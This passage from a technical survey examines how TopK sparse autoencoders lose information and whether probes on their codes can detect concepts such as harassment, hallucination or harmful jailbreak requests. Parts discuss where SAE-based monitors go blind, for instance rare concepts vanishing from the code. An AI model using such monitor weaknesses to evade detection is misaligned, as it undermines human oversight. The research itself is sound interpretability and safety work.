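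The treatment of the activations can matter enormously. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on ten models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B. Many language models produce a few huge values on certain tokens, often the first of a text, which other tokens use as a resting place for their attention. These values make one direction, the first principal component, account for 70–99.9% of the variance in the layers they studied. The total share of variance that an SAE misses is then

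U_total = w U_first + (1 − w) U_rest

where w is the first component's share of the variance, and U_first and U_rest are the shares missed along that component and outside it. SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so U_total is close to (1 − w) U_rest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.999. The SAEs missed 33% of the variance outside the first component, but because that variance is only a thousandth of the total, they could report 99.96% of variance explained.

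Across the ten models, the SAEs missed 12–33% of the variance outside the first component. They had only four latents per dimension of x, so larger ones would presumably do better. Delisle and Tan also tried removing the first component before the SAE and adding it back afterwards. This cut the error outside that component by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested. Leaving out the first token of each text is simpler and works on some models. It lowered the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share in Qwen-2.5-7B was still 99.7%. Scaling every activation to length 1, as the OpenAI experiments did, also gives the huge activations less weight.

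### Putting the cut latents back

Gao and colleagues tested whether keeping more latents after training would reduce the reconstruction error, as one might expect if the error came mainly from latents that TopK had cut. They trained an SAE with one k and then ran it with another. The error fell slightly when they kept a few more latents than in training, but rose substantially when they kept many more. They describe this as a sort of overfitting to the trained value of k. Prediction loss, measured by running the language model on the reconstruction, worsened less.

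A short calculation shows how restoring a latent can do harm. Let e be the reconstruction error and g_j the decoder direction of a latent that TopK cut, with length 1. Adding the latent back with its score p_j changes the squared error by

p_j² − 2 p_j (g_j · e)

Restoring a latent with a positive score lowers the squared error only if p_j is less than twice g_j · e. In the earlier example, a latent had a score of 2.9, with 2 from crosstalk with a survivor and 0.9 from the reconstruction error. If its encoder and decoder directions are the same, then g_j · e = 0.9, and restoring the full score raises the squared error by 3.19, whereas restoring only 0.9 would lower it by 0.81. Restoring the full score counts the crosstalk twice, because the decoder has already added the survivor's contribution. With hundreds of restored latents, many such mistakes can add up.

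The suppressed scores can still be useful to a classifier. The decoder has to use each score at full strength, whereas a probe can learn a smaller weight for it and use the latents that TopK keeps to subtract the crosstalk. The pre-activations normally determine x exactly, so the test shows that the decoder isn't fitted to use them, not that they lack information. For the same reason, the small improvement just above the trained k doesn't measure how much TopK removes. Measuring that would require restoring latents and re-optimising their values.

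Training can largely fix the problem. Gao and colleagues' Multi-TopK method adds a second reconstruction to the loss, made with four times as many latents and given an eighth of the weight:

L(k) + L(4k)/8

This loss also trains the latents ranked between k and 4k on a token, so their scores have to be useful to the decoder. With it, the error kept falling as the number of latents used at test time increased, but the error at the original k was slightly higher. Balagansky and colleagues extended the idea by averaging the loss over every number of latents from 1 to 128. Their single SAE matched or beat SAEs trained separately for k = 32, 64 and 128, so the increase in error at the original k may be avoidable, at least on Gemma 2 2B. They also tested an ordinary SAE trained at k = 128 with smaller values of k. Many more latents then almost never fired, which suggests that some had learned to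 appear only near the bottom of the top 128.

A related test replaces TopK with JumpReLU after training, using one fixed threshold for all latents. Tillman and Mossing made this swap in their GPT-4o probes, so a large loss from the swap itself would be a concern. Gao and colleagues found that the two rules gave the same error when the average number of active latents was below the trained k. Above that, JumpReLU was worse, though the difference nearly disappeared with Multi-TopK. At the trained k of 64, Balagansky and colleagues measured a small drop in explained variance, from 0.8577 to 0.8511.

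### Wrong values on the survivors

Even when TopK picks the right latents, the encoder may give them the wrong strengths. Suppose x is the sum of two concepts with strengths 4 and 2.5, whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2. An encoder that projects x onto each direction gives scores of 4.5 and 3.3, because each score includes a contribution from the other concept. The reconstruction is too long, and its squared error is 4% of the squared length of x, although no latent is missing. A trained encoder can adjust its rows to reduce this interference, but it has to use the same rows whichever other latents are active.

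Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by re-optimising the values of the active latents and changing nothing else, which isolates the error caused by those values. This refinement noticeably reduced the error of both ReLU and TopK SAEs and improved the language model's predictions when the model ran on the reconstructions. The TopK values needed smaller changes than the ReLU values, and refining the ReLU values closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK.

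Wrong values are probably the least serious of the three problems for a probe. If the values of two latents that TopK keeps each include some of the other's signal, a linear probe trained on both can learn to correct for it. The probe can do much less to recover a concept whose latent is zero.

### What the dictionary never learned

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a linear map from x predicts the error vector. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 (JumpReLU) and Llama 3.1 8B (TopK, k = 50), fitted the map on 150,000 tokens, and tested it on 97,000 others. It predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. A linear probe on x also predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error, so it could be used to identify the tokens that the SAE would reconstruct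 badly.

Some predictability is inevitable because the error is a fixed function of x, which anyone who has the SAE can compute exactly. It is informative that a *linear* map predicts so much of the error, because this means that the SAE misses some directions of activation space fairly consistently. Engels and colleagues checked that the map was not just undoing shrinkage. If it were, its predictions would point almost exactly along x, but their cosine similarity with x was about 0.5.

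To interpret the result, they model the error as a sum of three parts:

error = features not yet learned + dense structure + error that the SAE introduces

Dense structure is anything that doesn't reduce to a few directions per token, such as noise. Introduced error comes from features that the SAE learned but represents with the wrong direction or strength. This includes latents that TopK cuts, because it wrongly sets their strength to zero. Engels and colleagues argue that the linearly predictable part of the error is mostly unlearned features and dense structure, and that the rest is mostly introduced error.

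Several experiments fit this reading. In middle layers, the predictable part shrank as the SAEs grew, which is expected if larger SAEs learn some of the missing features. At a fixed L0, the unpredictable part stayed about the same as the SAEs grew, but it was smaller in SAEs with a higher L0. In this it resembles the floor in OpenAI's scaling law, which depends on k and not on n. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of one SAE's error. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both parts harmed the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

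The division is only approximate. In tests by Engels and colleagues, it recovered known amounts of noise well on activations built from an SAE's own latents but failed on sums of random vectors.

Another experiment aimed to improve the encoder without changing the decoder. An algorithm called gradient pursuit chose new latents and values for each token, keeping the number of active latents the same. This lowered the unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. So replacing some latents with better ones and correcting their values gains little at the same L0. The remaining error must come from allowing too few latents or from the dictionary itself, though a better search might have reduced it somewhat further.

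The dictionary can account for a large share of what is missing. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general SAEs for Gemma 2 with SAEs trained for a specific domain and found that the specialised ones explained about 15–20% more variance at every L0. Both kinds used the same number of active latents, so the difference came from what they had learned. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) lists two reasons why SAEs might miss structure: activations may contain an enormous number of very rare features, or SAEs may make wrong assumptions about the structure, for instance when a feature has several dimensions. In both cases, the scores before TopK would include no single latent for the concept, though a probe could still find it by combining those scores.

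### Low error can hide a lost concept

Squared error is an average over tokens and directions, so losing a rare concept hardly changes it. If a concept appears on one token in 10,000 and supplies 1% of the squared length there, an SAE that loses it completely adds one millionth of the average squared length to its error. This increase is too small to notice next to a total error of 14% or 30%, but a monitor looking for that concept would have nothing left to detect.

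A reconstruction with low error can still lose information that the language model uses. Gao and colleagues found that the activation at the first token of a text was unusually easy to reconstruct relative to its large size, but replacing it with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than doing so at other positions.

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's features to check an SAE against, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. An SAE can apparently explain most of the variance with directions that don't correspond to any of the true features.

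A classifier trained on the reconstruction error shows whether a particular concept is still readable from what the SAE left out. This is a more direct test of whether the concept is gone than the size of the error, since the missing part may consist of noise or other concepts even when the error is high.

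## Inspecting the latents that TopK sets to zero

If nearly all the scores that TopK sets to zero are false positives, TopK removes mostly noise from the code, and a probe that reads the pre-activations mostly gets that noise back. Researchers have investigated this by examining what individual latents fire on, when they are inactive, and what their scores were in those cases.

### The case for removing small activations

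Gao and colleagues claim that clamping small activations to zero makes latents easier to interpret. The claim is about random examples of a latent's activity, because its strongest examples can look consistent even when its weak activations fall on unrelated text. They tested the claim with an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a program that describes each latent with short token patterns.

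N2G starts from up to 16 passages that activate the latent. It trims each passage from the front and keeps the shortest ending that still activates the latent to at least half its original strength. Then it replaces the remaining tokens with padding to find which ones aren't needed to activate the latent, and turns those into wildcards. It also adds padding at the start to check whether the latent depends on the token's position in the text.

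Recall and precision measure how well the patterns fit. Recall is the share of the latent's activations that the patterns match, measured on up to 16 further examples. Precision is the share of matching tokens on which the latent fires. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A pattern that matched every "stop" would have perfect recall but poor precision.

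On GPT-2 small, the patterns for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall and more than 0.9 times the precision of those for ReLU latents. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations.

That is a fair reading for latents that track words and phrases, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the cut. The TopK and ReLU SAEs had the same number of latents and a similar L0, so their latents fired about equally often on average, but they were separate SAEs with different training losses. The comparison therefore shows that one training method gives tidier latents than another. Nobody scored the same latent before and after the cut. N2G also samples only non-zero activations, so it leaves out the scores that TopK removed. These could affect the result only through precision, which falls when a pattern matches a token on which TopK has set the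 latent to zero. This may partly explain why precision was slightly lower.

The N2G test is close to useless for abstract concepts. A threat can be "you will regret this" or a remark about how easily old houses burn, and no short token pattern covers both. If a threat latent fired weakly on the remark about houses, N2G's patterns would probably miss that activation, and removing the activation would improve the latent's score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that N2G captures only very simple patterns. For one latent they show, its patterns had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

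Another of their measurements supports using a larger k, which keeps more latents. They removed latents one at a time and measured how widely GPT-2 small's predictions changed across the vocabulary, for the current token and later ones. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible predictions, compared with 60% for removing a coordinate of the raw activation. They regard narrow effects as a sign of a natural feature. Latents from SAEs with a larger k had narrower effects, though this trend had reversed by k = 512, and they were harder to describe with token patterns.

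### How many scores are positive before the cut

Almost every pre-activation is non-zero, so it is more useful to count the positive ones. Chen and colleagues did this for TopK SAEs with about 66,000 latents and k between 50 and 600, trained on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They plotted reconstruction error against the fraction of active latents twice, first counting only the latents that TopK kept and then counting every latent with a positive pre-activation.

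TopK did as well as the paper's method, which adjusts each latent's bias until the latent fires at roughly a chosen rate, when only the latents that TopK keeps were counted. It was clearly worse when every latent with a positive score was counted. TopK reaches its low L0 by discarding many positive scores at the last step, whereas the paper's method trains the encoder to produce few of them.

The number of positive scores could be very large. Chen and colleagues note that with all the encoder's biases at zero, a latent would score above zero on about half of all tokens. That would mean 33,000 positive scores per token, of which TopK would keep at most 600. The rate for random latents in the first-letter measurements is lower, at 2–12%, but in an SAE with 65,536 latents it would still mean about 1,300 to 7,900 positive scores per token, of which TopK would keep 20.

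One token can hardly express thousands of concepts, so most of these scores must be crosstalk or noise. TopK training does little to reduce them because it adjusts a latent mainly on tokens where that latent is among the k largest. A positive score is therefore very weak evidence that a concept is present, and replacing TopK with ReLU after training would add many false positives along with the few real signals.

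### Adjectives that switch off a noun's latents

If latents stand for concepts, the latents for "shovel" should stay active when the text calls the shovel yellow. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this on 200 nouns. They placed each noun in the sentence "This is a …" and added up to five compatible adjectives, such as words for colour, size or condition. For each version, they recorded which latents were active on the noun's tokens.

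Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off 20–60% of the latents that were active for the noun alone. The share grew with the number of adjectives and with depth in the model. In deeper layers, a single adjective switched off about half of these latents.

With TopK, some loss is unavoidable because, as Bolik and colleagues remark, a fixed k forces old latents out whenever new ones come in. Suppose k = 32 and the noun is a single token. If "yellow" brings in six new latents, six of the original 32 must leave, a loss of 19%, even if all of them still apply. But a fixed k can't be the main cause of the losses in general, because they were similar in size in SAEs that let the number of active latents grow.

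To find out what happened to the lost latents, Bolik and colleagues looked at the latents' pre-activations. They classified a pre-activation as near zero if it was between −θ and θ, and as negative if it was below −θ. For JumpReLU SAEs, θ was based on the learned threshold, and for other types it was 0.1. The table gives the results on the noun's tokens for lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer.

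| Model | SAE type | Scores of the lost latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | JumpReLU | Mostly near zero (about 80% in the 270M model) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Described as both TopK and JumpReLU | Near zero much more often than negative |
| Mistral-7B | ReLU | Almost all negative |
| GPT-2 small | TopK | Few in either category |

With a threshold of θ = 1, "near zero" includes a score of 0.9, which could come from a real concept that barely missed the cut. The Gemma result therefore shows that the model's activation seldom pointed strongly away from the lost latents, but not that their concepts had gone. The Mistral result is hard to compare with it because a ReLU latent only turns off at a score of zero or below, so "near zero" covers only scores from −0.1 to 0. The size of pre-activations also varies between models, so 0.1 may be large in one and negligible in another.

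GPT-2 small is the clearest TopK case in the table and also the oddest row. Few of its lost latents fell into either category. Outranking would explain this, because TopK can set a latent to zero even when its score is well above 0.1 if k others score higher, and neither category includes such latents. This would also fit the first-letter measurements, in which TopK had usually removed a latent whose score was still positive.

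However, some of the latents lost from "shovel" may represent something that the adjective changes, such as whether the noun directly follows "a". The first adjective usually came with the biggest loss, which fits this explanation, and later ones removed fewer of the remaining latents. The 20–60% figure therefore probably overstates how much of the noun's meaning disappears from the code.

Bolik and colleagues also ran each layer's SAE on the activations of earlier layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. So while processing the longer phrase, the model had often computed something that matched the lost latent. It is less clear whether that information was still in the activation at the later layer.

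Interference is one possible cause. Simulating it by adding random combinations of latent directions to the noun's activation switched off a comparable share of latents in some layers, but didn't reproduce the increase with depth in the Gemma models. In an automatic test of how well GPT-4o-mini could describe each latent, the lost latents scored slightly lower than the ones that remained. The difference was often within the error bars, so the test only weakly supports the idea that TopK removes the less meaningful latents first.

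### Feature absorption

A latent can also fail to fire on a clear instance of its concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in a Gemma-2-2B SAE that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It did so quite well, with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent specific to that word fired instead.

The "short" latent supplied the "starts with S" information in place of the general latent. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" suffered far more than when they switched off any other latent. When they first removed the "starts with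 S" component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and reproduced it in a toy SAE with four latents and four true features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned each one perfectly. They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, just as "short" always comes with "starts with S". After that change, the latent for feature 0 fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the latent for feature 1 produced the sum of both features.

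The SAE learns this combined latent because it reduces the number of active latents. On a token that has both features, two separate latents would each have a value of 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of the features gives the same perfect reconstruction with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. TopK has no L1 penalty, but using one latent instead of two frees one of the k places for another latent, which can reduce the reconstruction error.

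When k is too small, TopK drops latents that the decoder could have used, and their information ends up in the reconstruction error. Absorption instead leaves the information in the code, under another latent. Keeping more latents at inference doesn't fix absorption and can make the reconstruction worse. In the toy case, restoring the latent for feature 0 would add that feature a second time and raise the squared error from 0 to 1. A person who relies on the "starts with S" latent alone will miss the word "short", but a linear probe that reads the whole code can avoid this error by also giving weight to the "short" latent, provided its training data include enough examples of "short".

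The two faults are related, though. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in hundreds of SAEs, mostly JumpReLU, and found more of it in those with a lower L0 or more latents. It also appeared in the TopK SAEs they trained on Llama 3.2 1B. They concluded that adjusting L0 and the number of latents isn't enough to eliminate it. The later first-letter measurements were more encouraging for TopK, since specific latents rarely replaced the letter latent in SAEs trained with k of at least 160. But as L0 rose in Chanin and colleagues' SAEs, first-letter latents fired on more tokens with the wrong letter, even though they missed fewer tokens with the right one.

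The absorption rates are probably underestimates. Chanin and colleagues counted a case only if the general latent was completely inactive and a single other latent had a much larger effect than the rest, so they missed cases where the effect was spread across several latents. Their method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token.

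Bolik and colleagues argue that absorption doesn't explain most of the losses in the adjective experiment. The Gemma 3 SAEs used Matryoshka training, which trains the first latents in the list to reconstruct the activation without the later ones and so encourages general latents to stay active. If absorption were the main cause, these SAEs should have behaved differently from the others, but their losses followed broadly the same trends.

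### Latents that fire on much of the text

Some latents have the opposite problem and fire so often that they look like noise. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied these dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents didn't have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the activations and aren't just an accident of training.

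Most of the very dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent activation normally can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues found such pairs in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

Sun and colleagues also explained what some of the dense latents do. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. In early layers, some distinguish nouns, verbs and other content words from words such as "the" and "in". In the last layers, some influence how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and others promote tokens that start with a particular letter. But they explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

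A small score can be informative for latents that track position. To find these latents, Sun and colleagues projected the model's activation onto each latent's decoder direction rather than using the latents' activations, because they expected the direction to encode position whether or not the value exceeded the threshold. On a scale that runs from the start of a paragraph to its end, a value near the middle indicates a position about halfway through. TopK may set both latents of a pair to zero there, and a probe then can't distinguish "halfway through" from "no information".

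Dense latents also take up some of the k places that TopK allows per token. In a JumpReLU SAE at layer 25, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents that promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter. These made up 20% of the dense latents, which implies about 105 in total. Each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so more than ten must be active on an average token. If a TopK SAE with k = 32 had the same dense latents, firing as often, they would occupy about a third of its places.

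### Telling noise from signal

Most zeroed scores look like noise, because thousands of latents can have positive scores on a token and usually only a few of them can be related to it. To judge whether a zeroed score reflects a concept, it helps to compare it with the same latent's scores on text without that concept. A score of 0.9 is good evidence of the concept if the latent rarely gets above 0.2 on such text, but means little if it often reaches 0.9.

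In a similar test, the zeroed scores of the first-letter latents were positive far more often than those of random latents. But much of this signal is redundant for a probe that reads the whole code, because TopK kept the more specific latent, which can supply the same information.

The zeroed scores most worth recovering belong to latents outranked by unrelated ones, because the latents TopK keeps may not carry the same information. For example, a latent for threats could be outranked when a mild threat appears in a passage full of names and technical terms, as could a dense latent whose score is near the middle of its range. To identify such cases, a researcher needs labelled text to test whether a latent's zeroed scores are consistently higher when its concept is present, and whether they improve a classifier that already uses the kept latents.

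## Probes on a single token

The most direct test of whether the zeroed scores matter is to train two probes on one token from each labelled text, one on its latent activations z and the other on its pre-activations p, using the same SAE and fitting procedure. A third probe, on the raw activation x, serves as a reference. OpenAI has run something close to this three-way comparison. Most other studies compare only x with z, so the gaps they find also reflect whatever the SAE never learned.

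### OpenAI's probes on GPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing took activations from about three quarters of the way through GPT-4o, where their probes worked best. They had four tasks, with 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing:

| Task | Texts | Positive test examples | Negative test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Passages that experts labelled for OpenAI's moderation categories | 149 | 373 |
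| Violence | The same passages | 222 | 300 |
| Hallucination | GPT-4o's answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions | 1,013 | 1,017 |
| Sentiment | Film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes | 871 | 835 |

The hallucination task included only questions that GPT-4o got right in all five sampled answers or wrong in all five. No question appeared in both the training and the test set.

They trained the SAE on 136 billion tokens of text like GPT-4o's training data, then fine-tuned it on 7.7 billion tokens of chat. None of this data was specific to the four tasks. TopK keeps only 64 of the SAE's roughly 512,000 scores, or 0.012%, so they also probed the pre-activations. Each SAE probe used the Q = 1,000 latents with the largest difference between class means.

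For the probe on latent activations, Tillman and Mossing replaced TopK with JumpReLU, using one shared threshold. They did this to copy an earlier method from Anthropic, whose SAE used ReLU, and because a fixed threshold let them compute each latent without computing the others.

Replacing TopK with a shared threshold removes the competition between latents. In the earlier mild-threat example, TopK's cutoff was 0.5 in a plain message and 3 in a dense passage. Suppose the shared threshold is 1.5. A threat latent with a score of 2 passes in both texts, but TopK would drop it from the dense passage. With a score of 0.9, it fails in both, but TopK would keep it in the plain message. So strict TopK could have done better or worse than the tested version, depending on how dense the texts were.

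On sentiment, the probe on the last token's pre-activations was competitive with the probe on its raw activation. The probe on the last token's latent activations beat an SAE probe that pooled over the whole review, but Tillman and Mossing don't describe it as competitive with the raw probe. They name last-token pre-activations as one of their two most successful SAE methods, and the other pools latent activations over the text. One would expect this pattern if the TopK cut makes single-token probes perform worse. They present the results as curves without listing AUROC values, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

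The size of the test sets limits how small a difference in AUROC can be measured. At an AUROC of 0.9, the usual approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.035 for harassment and 0.015 for sentiment. Two probes scored on the same texts share much of this variation, so comparing them can detect somewhat smaller differences, but a difference of 0.005 would probably not be detectable in either task.

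A linear probe on pre-activations is a raw probe in other coordinates, so with plenty of data it can be expected to match the raw probe at best, or come close. Its success on sentiment means that its 1,000 encoder rows cover the direction that separates positive reviews from negative ones, but not that the SAE has a latent for sentiment.

Sentiment may be an unusually good task for a last-token probe. Tillman and Mossing suggest that most of the signal is in the last token's activation, because earlier research found that language models summarise sentiment at certain tokens, such as punctuation. In harassment detection, by contrast, a threat in the second sentence of a long conversation may leave little trace in the final token's activation. If the information isn't in x at that token, p and z can't contain it either, and comparing the three will show no loss from the cut.

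Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They added a question to the end of each passage, asking whether it contained violence, for instance, and trained a raw probe on the last token after the question. This probe did better than one on the last token of the bare passage, especially with little training data. Tillman and Mossing think the question makes the model collect the relevant information at the last token. When they applied their SAE probes to the same prompted text for harassment, the benefits of the two methods did not add up to much. (Prompting requires running the model again on the passage, whereas an ordinary probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway.)

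### The 61-task metric

The 61 classification tasks that Gao and colleagues used to score their SAEs can look like a much larger test of single latents. They trained a logistic regression on every latent separately and kept the result of the best one. For each task, the probe loss is

min over i, w, b of −E[y log σ(w p_i + b) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w p_i + b))]

Here y is the label, 0 or 1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. The expression inside the brackets is close to zero when the probe gives the correct label a probability near 1, and very negative when that probability is near 0, so a lower loss is better.

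Because p_i is a pre-activation, the metric can't measure what survives the cut, but it can show how k affects training. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, the scores improved as k increased, then got worse again, and were poor at k = 512. Since the probe uses values from before the cut, k can only have affected the scores through training. An SAE trained with a larger k can therefore have better encoder directions as well as a milder cut. Any study that finds better probes in SAEs with higher L0 has to consider both explanations.

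Gao and colleagues also found that TopK latents generally scored better than ReLU latents, and that both scored much better than single coordinates of the raw activation. Larger SAEs tended to score better, although having more latents makes it more likely that one happens to fit a task. Gao and colleagues call the metric quite noisy and point out that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

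### Raw probes against SAE probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of x and z at the last token. Their main experiments used layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B and JumpReLU SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. The texts ranged from 5 to 1,024 tokens. In the standard setting, each probe had up to 1,024 training examples, and the test sets averaged 1,945 examples.

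"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tests whether SAE probes help someone who already has good methods. For each task, the study trained five kinds of classifier on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. It selected the one that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on the test set, then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. An SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

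They also report that last-token SAE probes outperform the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. This can't be a share of all 113, because two wins would be 1.8% and three would be 2.7%. The figure appears alongside an experiment on a random subset of the tasks, and one win in 46 would give that figure.

On average, SAE probes didn't do meaningfully better in harder conditions either, at any level of difficulty. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and mislabeled up to half of the training examples. They had expected SAE probes to do better in these conditions because a few meaningful inputs should be harder to overfit than thousands of arbitrary ones.

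The results with different SAEs are more relevant to the cut. Probes worked better on SAEs with a higher L0, while the number of latents hardly mattered. This would be expected if a severe cut removes useful information. But the SAEs with different L0 were trained separately, so the improvement may also come from better encoder directions, as in the 61-task metric. Probes on each SAE's pre-activations would distinguish these explanations, because they would improve with L0 only if the directions did.

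The comparison closest to TopK is a replication on layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, using an SAE with about 128,000 latents and an L0 of 55. SAE probes again failed to beat the baselines in standard conditions, except on a few tasks where they did clearly better, and they didn't help when data was scarce, classes were imbalanced or labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues describe the Llama SAEs as TopK, but Engels and colleagues give k = 50 for the public Llama 3.1 8B SAEs they studied. If both papers used SAEs from the same collection, an average of 55 active latents means that the number varied by token and that a threshold had replaced strict TopK here too.

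### Why a last-token SAE probe fails

One of the 113 tasks is to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent in a Gemma SAE did this with an AUROC above 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

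A zero on the French phrase could have two causes. The encoder row may respond only to the English words, so the SAE has no general latent for living rooms. Or the row may give the French phrase a moderate positive score that falls below the latent's threshold, in which case the information was present until the threshold removed it. The latent activation is zero in both cases, but the pre-activation would differ. Across eight tasks with altered test data, three of which involved a change of language, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression on x.

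A last-token probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. On a task that asks whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text, one latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 even though it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A raw probe picked up the same difference. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. In a case like this, all three inputs would do well, and the comparison would not show how they handle harder concepts.

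When a task labels every word, the probe reads the same token that the label describes, which avoids the problem of where the information is. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro et al., 2026) trains probes to distinguish nouns, verbs, determiners and other parts of speech in a corpus of about 250,000 English tokens. It uses layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and a public SAE with 131,072 latents. The software behind this SAE follows OpenAI's TopK design.

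| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Average F1 over the categories |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent activations | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Raw activations, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Word embeddings, before the first layer | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The SAE probe made mistakes on 12% of tokens and the raw probe on 8%, so using the SAE increased errors by half. The SAE probe also did no better than a probe on the embedding, which represents the word before the model has processed its context. An activation at layer 30 can reveal whether "drink" is a noun, as in "the drink", or a verb, as in "to drink", but an embedding can't. These error rates don't establish that the SAE lost exactly this contextual information, because the two probes may have made their mistakes on different words.

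The number of inputs probably explains little of the four-percentage-point gap. The SAE probe had about an eighth as many inputs as the raw probe, which is consistent with it using the 498 latents that Bondielli and colleagues selected as most relevant. They report that this set performed about as well as the full code. Their comparison doesn't include a probe on pre-activations, so the gap could come from the TopK cut or from the SAE's dictionary.

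### Probing the reconstruction error

If a concept is missing from the code, a probe may still find it in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, they trained probes to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. They used the middle layer of two models, a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million latents. The training data for both SAEs included extra biology text. The team trained the probes on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one labelled "human".

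In a last-token experiment on Sonnet, researchers first trained a probe on the reconstruction error alone, then gave its predicted probability to the SAE probe as an additional input. This closed the gap on datasets where the SAE probe had done worse than the raw probe.

That result is less surprising than it looks, because x̂ is a linear function of z, so a probe given both z and the whole error vector can recover the raw activation x exactly. Bricken and colleagues added only one number derived from the error, but it was the number most useful for the task. The experiment does show that, on those datasets, the error contained information that the SAE probe lacked.

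More surprisingly, the probe on the error alone did about as well as the probes on the latent activations and on x. Bricken and colleagues suggest that shrinkage from their SAE's L1 penalty may leave a little of each feature in the error. They didn't investigate further, and they ask readers to treat the whole report like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

Suppose a concept is present with a strength of 4, but the penalty has reduced its latent activation to 3.2. The decoder reproduces 3.2 and leaves 0.8 in the error, in the same direction. Texts without the concept leave no such remainder. A probe can multiply the 0.8 by five, so the remainder ranks the texts as well as the original would, provided the rest of the error doesn't obscure it. The concept is then readable from both the code and the error, so a good score on the error doesn't prove that the code lost anything.

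This explanation doesn't carry over directly to TopK, which has no L1 penalty and showed no shrinkage in tests by Gao and colleagues. Individual latent values can still be wrong and leave small remnants in the error. A latent that TopK sets to zero leaves much more, because the error keeps everything it would have added beyond what the remaining latents contribute. If a probe on a TopK SAE's error classified as well as the probe on Anthropic's did, the zeroed latents would be a more plausible cause than shrinkage, though features the SAE never learned would be another.

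### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results that led them to give SAE research a lower priority. Their task was to detect whether a user is asking a chat model for something harmful, even when the request includes a jailbreak (text designed to get around the model's safety training). They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples.

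This study is valuable because of its second test set, which has 3,850 examples from other datasets and includes jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. It also contains harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected SAE probes to do relatively well here, because a probe on a few meaningful latents should be less likely than a probe on raw activations to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

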